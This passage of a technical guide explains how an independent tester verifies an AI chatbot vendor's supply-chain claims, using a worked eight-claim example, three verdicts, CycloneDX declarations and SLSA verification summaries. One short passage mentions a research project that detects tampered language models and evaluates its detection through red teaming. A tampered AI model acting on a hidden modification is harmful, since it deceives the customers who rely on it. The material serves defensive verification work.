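The detection rate can also help estimate how many real discrepancies the tester missed. If the tester later finds seven in Northquay's actual release, the estimated total is 7 / 0.7 = 10, which means about three were missed. This assumes that real discrepancies are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the planter thinks only of obvious faults, the detection rate will be too high.

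Red Hat Research's project has a similar problem because real examples of tampered models are rarely available. The project team plans to evaluate its detection methods through red teaming, in which people deliberately attack language models. The project description does not include detection rates.

### Three verdicts

Each claim gets one of three verdicts:

- Reproduced: the tester produced the fact again, and it matched under the rule in the plan.
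- Contradicted: the tester got a result that the plan says would contradict the claim, and has ruled out errors in the test.
- Not tested: the tester has no result that could have contradicted the claim. The report gives the reason.

The last definition covers claims the tester tried but failed to test, as well as those never attempted. If the tester recorded an encrypted connection but could not read it, no recording could have contradicted a claim about its contents. The same applies to a statistical test that would almost never detect a substitute model. A review or a signature check does not change the verdict.

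"Not tested" must never count as a pass, because Northquay could then, by refusing access, pass the claims it had most reason to hide. It does not count as a failure either, since Northquay may have a good reason to refuse, or the tester may have run out of time.

Details that Northquay openly withholds are not claims, so the report should list them separately.

### A worked example

Suppose Northquay releases version 3.1 of its chatbot with an inventory dated 1 September. A customer appoints and pays a tester, who works from 7 to 25 September. The tester has a test copy of the chatbot, its source code and access to a random sample of 59 of Northquay's 400 production servers. The tester narrows the plan to eight claims.

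| Claim | What would contradict it | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The published model has the root hash 2fa6…c81d. | A different hash | The hash is the same. | Reproduced |
| 2. Every production server loads that model. | One server that loads another model | 57 of 59 servers match. Two load version 3.0. | Contradicted |
| 3. The server program comes from source commit 88e2…05bb. | A rebuild with the same tools that gives a different program | The first rebuild differed. The second, with the correct compiler, matches. | Reproduced |
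| 4. The container image contains that program. | A program in the image with a different hash | The hash is the same. | Reproduced |
| 5. The inventory lists every component in the image. | One unlisted component | The image contains imgscale 4.1, which is not on the list. | Contradicted |
| 6. The chatbot contacts only the three listed destinations. | One contact with another host | The tester saw none in 300 conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 1% per conversation. | Reproduced, within that limit |
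| 7. The update server receives only a version number. | Any other data in the traffic | The tester could not decrypt the traffic. | Not tested |
| 8. Northquay's own training used only support-tickets-2025. | Evidence of other data in the training run | Northquay declined to open its training records. | Not tested |

Before publishing, the tester sent Northquay three discrepancies, on claims 2, 3 and 5. The one on claim 3 was a false alarm. Northquay's build record identified the compiler only by the label "stable", which the compiler's publisher had moved to a newer release before the tester's rebuild. Northquay replied with the hash of the compiler it had used.

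To check this explanation, the tester downloaded that compiler from its publisher, confirmed its hash, rebuilt the program and got 4d70…9ac3, the hash in the build record. The report still mentions the first mismatch, because anyone who repeats the test from the original record will have the same problem. It also recommends that Northquay record the compiler's hash in future.

Northquay's other replies did not change the verdicts. It said that the two servers with the old model had been offline during the update. This is plausible, but the claim was about every server. Based on two out of 59 sampled servers, we would expect about 14 in the whole fleet to have the old model, although with such a small sample the true number could be as low as two or above 40. Northquay also agreed that imgscale was missing and issued a corrected inventory. The verdict on claim 5 applies to the inventory of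 1 September, and the report notes the correction.

Reducing these eight verdicts to one percentage would be a mistake, because the percentage depends on how the untested claims are counted. The tester reproduced four of the eight claims, which is 50%. Leaving out the two untested claims makes it four out of six, or 67%. Counting them as passes makes it 75%, the figure a company would probably choose if it wanted to advertise the result.

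A percentage also depends on how the tester divides the inventory into claims. Suppose Northquay lists 186 components, and the tester counts the presence of each one as an additional claim. If all 186 are there, the tester has reproduced 190 of 194 claims, or 98%, although the problems are the same as before. And a percentage gives every claim the same weight, whether it concerns a minor library or the model that answers customers.

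### CycloneDX declarations

A customer with hundreds of suppliers cannot read every test report, so the tester should also publish the results in a form that software can process. The current version of CycloneDX, 1.7, has a section called "declarations" for this purpose. For claim 2, the main part might look like this:

```json
"declarations": {
  "assessors": [
    { "bom-ref": "tester-1",
      "thirdParty": true,
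      "organization": { "name": "Example Testing Ltd" } }
  ],
  "claims": [
    { "bom-ref": "claim-2",
      "target": "chatbot-3.1",
      "predicate": "Every production server loads model 3.1",
      "evidence": [ "servers-matching" ],
      "counterEvidence": [ "servers-deviating" ] }
  ],
  "evidence": [
    { "bom-ref": "servers-matching",
      "description": "57 of 59 sampled servers loaded model 3.1",
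      "created": "2026-09-16T15:20:00Z",
      "expires": "2026-12-16T00:00:00Z" },
    { "bom-ref": "servers-deviating",
      "description": "2 of 59 sampled servers loaded model 3.0",
      "created": "2026-09-16T15:20:00Z",
      "expires": "2026-12-16T00:00:00Z" }
  ],
  "attestations": [
    { "summary": "Claim 2: contradicted",
      "assessor": "tester-1",
      "map": [ { "claims": [ "claim-2" ] } ] }
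  ]
}
```

The "bom-ref" labels connect the parts, so a program can find the results for and against the claim. A complete file would also describe the target, identify the inventory the tester saved and include the tester's signature. The tester should publish the file as a separate document, because editing Northquay's inventory would make it hard to tell Northquay's statements from the tester's.

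The third-party flag means only that the assessor is outside the organisation that made the claims. A tester could set it to "true" even if Northquay chose and paid them and they used Northquay's own tools. The written report therefore has to explain how independent the tester was.

The format has no field for the three verdicts. Ecma International instead provides two optional scores from 0 to 1, one for how well a claim meets a requirement and one for confidence in that judgement. Each can include an explanation. The sample file in CycloneDX's *Attestations* gives a conformance score of 0.8, which is no clearer than a percentage unless the explanation is good. For an untested claim, a score of 0 would look like a failure and a score of 1 like a pass. The tester should leave the score out and put the verdict in the summary, as in the example.

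The tester doesn't know when Northquay will release the next version, so the expiry date can only be an outer limit.

### SLSA verification summaries

SLSA has a shorter format, the *verification summary*, for customers who want a yes or no answer. A verifier checks an artifact and its attestations against a policy and signs the result. Customers who trust the verifier do not need to see the attestations, so a supplier can keep the details of its build process confidential. SLSA (2025) describes the current version of the specification, 1.2, as backwards compatible with 1.1.

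For Northquay's container image, the tester could issue this summary:

| Field | Tester's entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Container image 1b6f…e274 |
| Verifier | The tester's identifier and the versions of the tools |
| Time verified | 25 September 2026 |
| Resource | The address from which customers download the image |
| Policy | The address and hash of a document that requires the verdict "reproduced" on claims 3, 4 and 5 |
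| Result | FAILED |
| Verified levels | FAILED |

The result can only be PASSED or FAILED. Here it is FAILED because imgscale was missing from the inventory. If the policy had required only claims 3 and 4, the same image would have passed, so a customer needs to read the policy as well as the result. Including the policy's hash prevents anyone from changing the policy later unnoticed.

The policy should also require the verdict "reproduced", and not merely the absence of a contradiction. Otherwise an untested claim would pass.

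If the image did pass, the tester would need another entry for the verified levels, which normally give a SLSA level, but a tester who has checked an inventory may not have assessed one. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, the documentation for its Macaron tool, shows one solution, which is to leave the list empty and report the result against the tool's own policy.

The summary has no expiry date, and the time of verification has been optional since version 1.1, so a tester should always include it. The hash in the subject gives some protection against old results. A customer who follows SLSA's instructions will compare the hash with the image they have and see that a summary for version 3.1 does not apply to version 3.2.

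This format suits claims about one artifact, such as claims 3 to 5, but not claim 2, which concerns a fleet of servers, or claim 6, which concerns behaviour. The summary also doesn't protect customers if someone has compromised the verifier, so SLSA advises them to consider carefully which verifiers they accept.

CycloneDX 2.0 may make disagreements easier to publish because a supplier's conclusion can appear beside an independent auditor's. Each finding will include the method, the tool, the evidence and the name of whoever made it. It will also record what an AI agent may do separately from what someone has observed it doing. The CycloneDX project expects to release the new version this autumn, and Ecma is likely to approve it in December.
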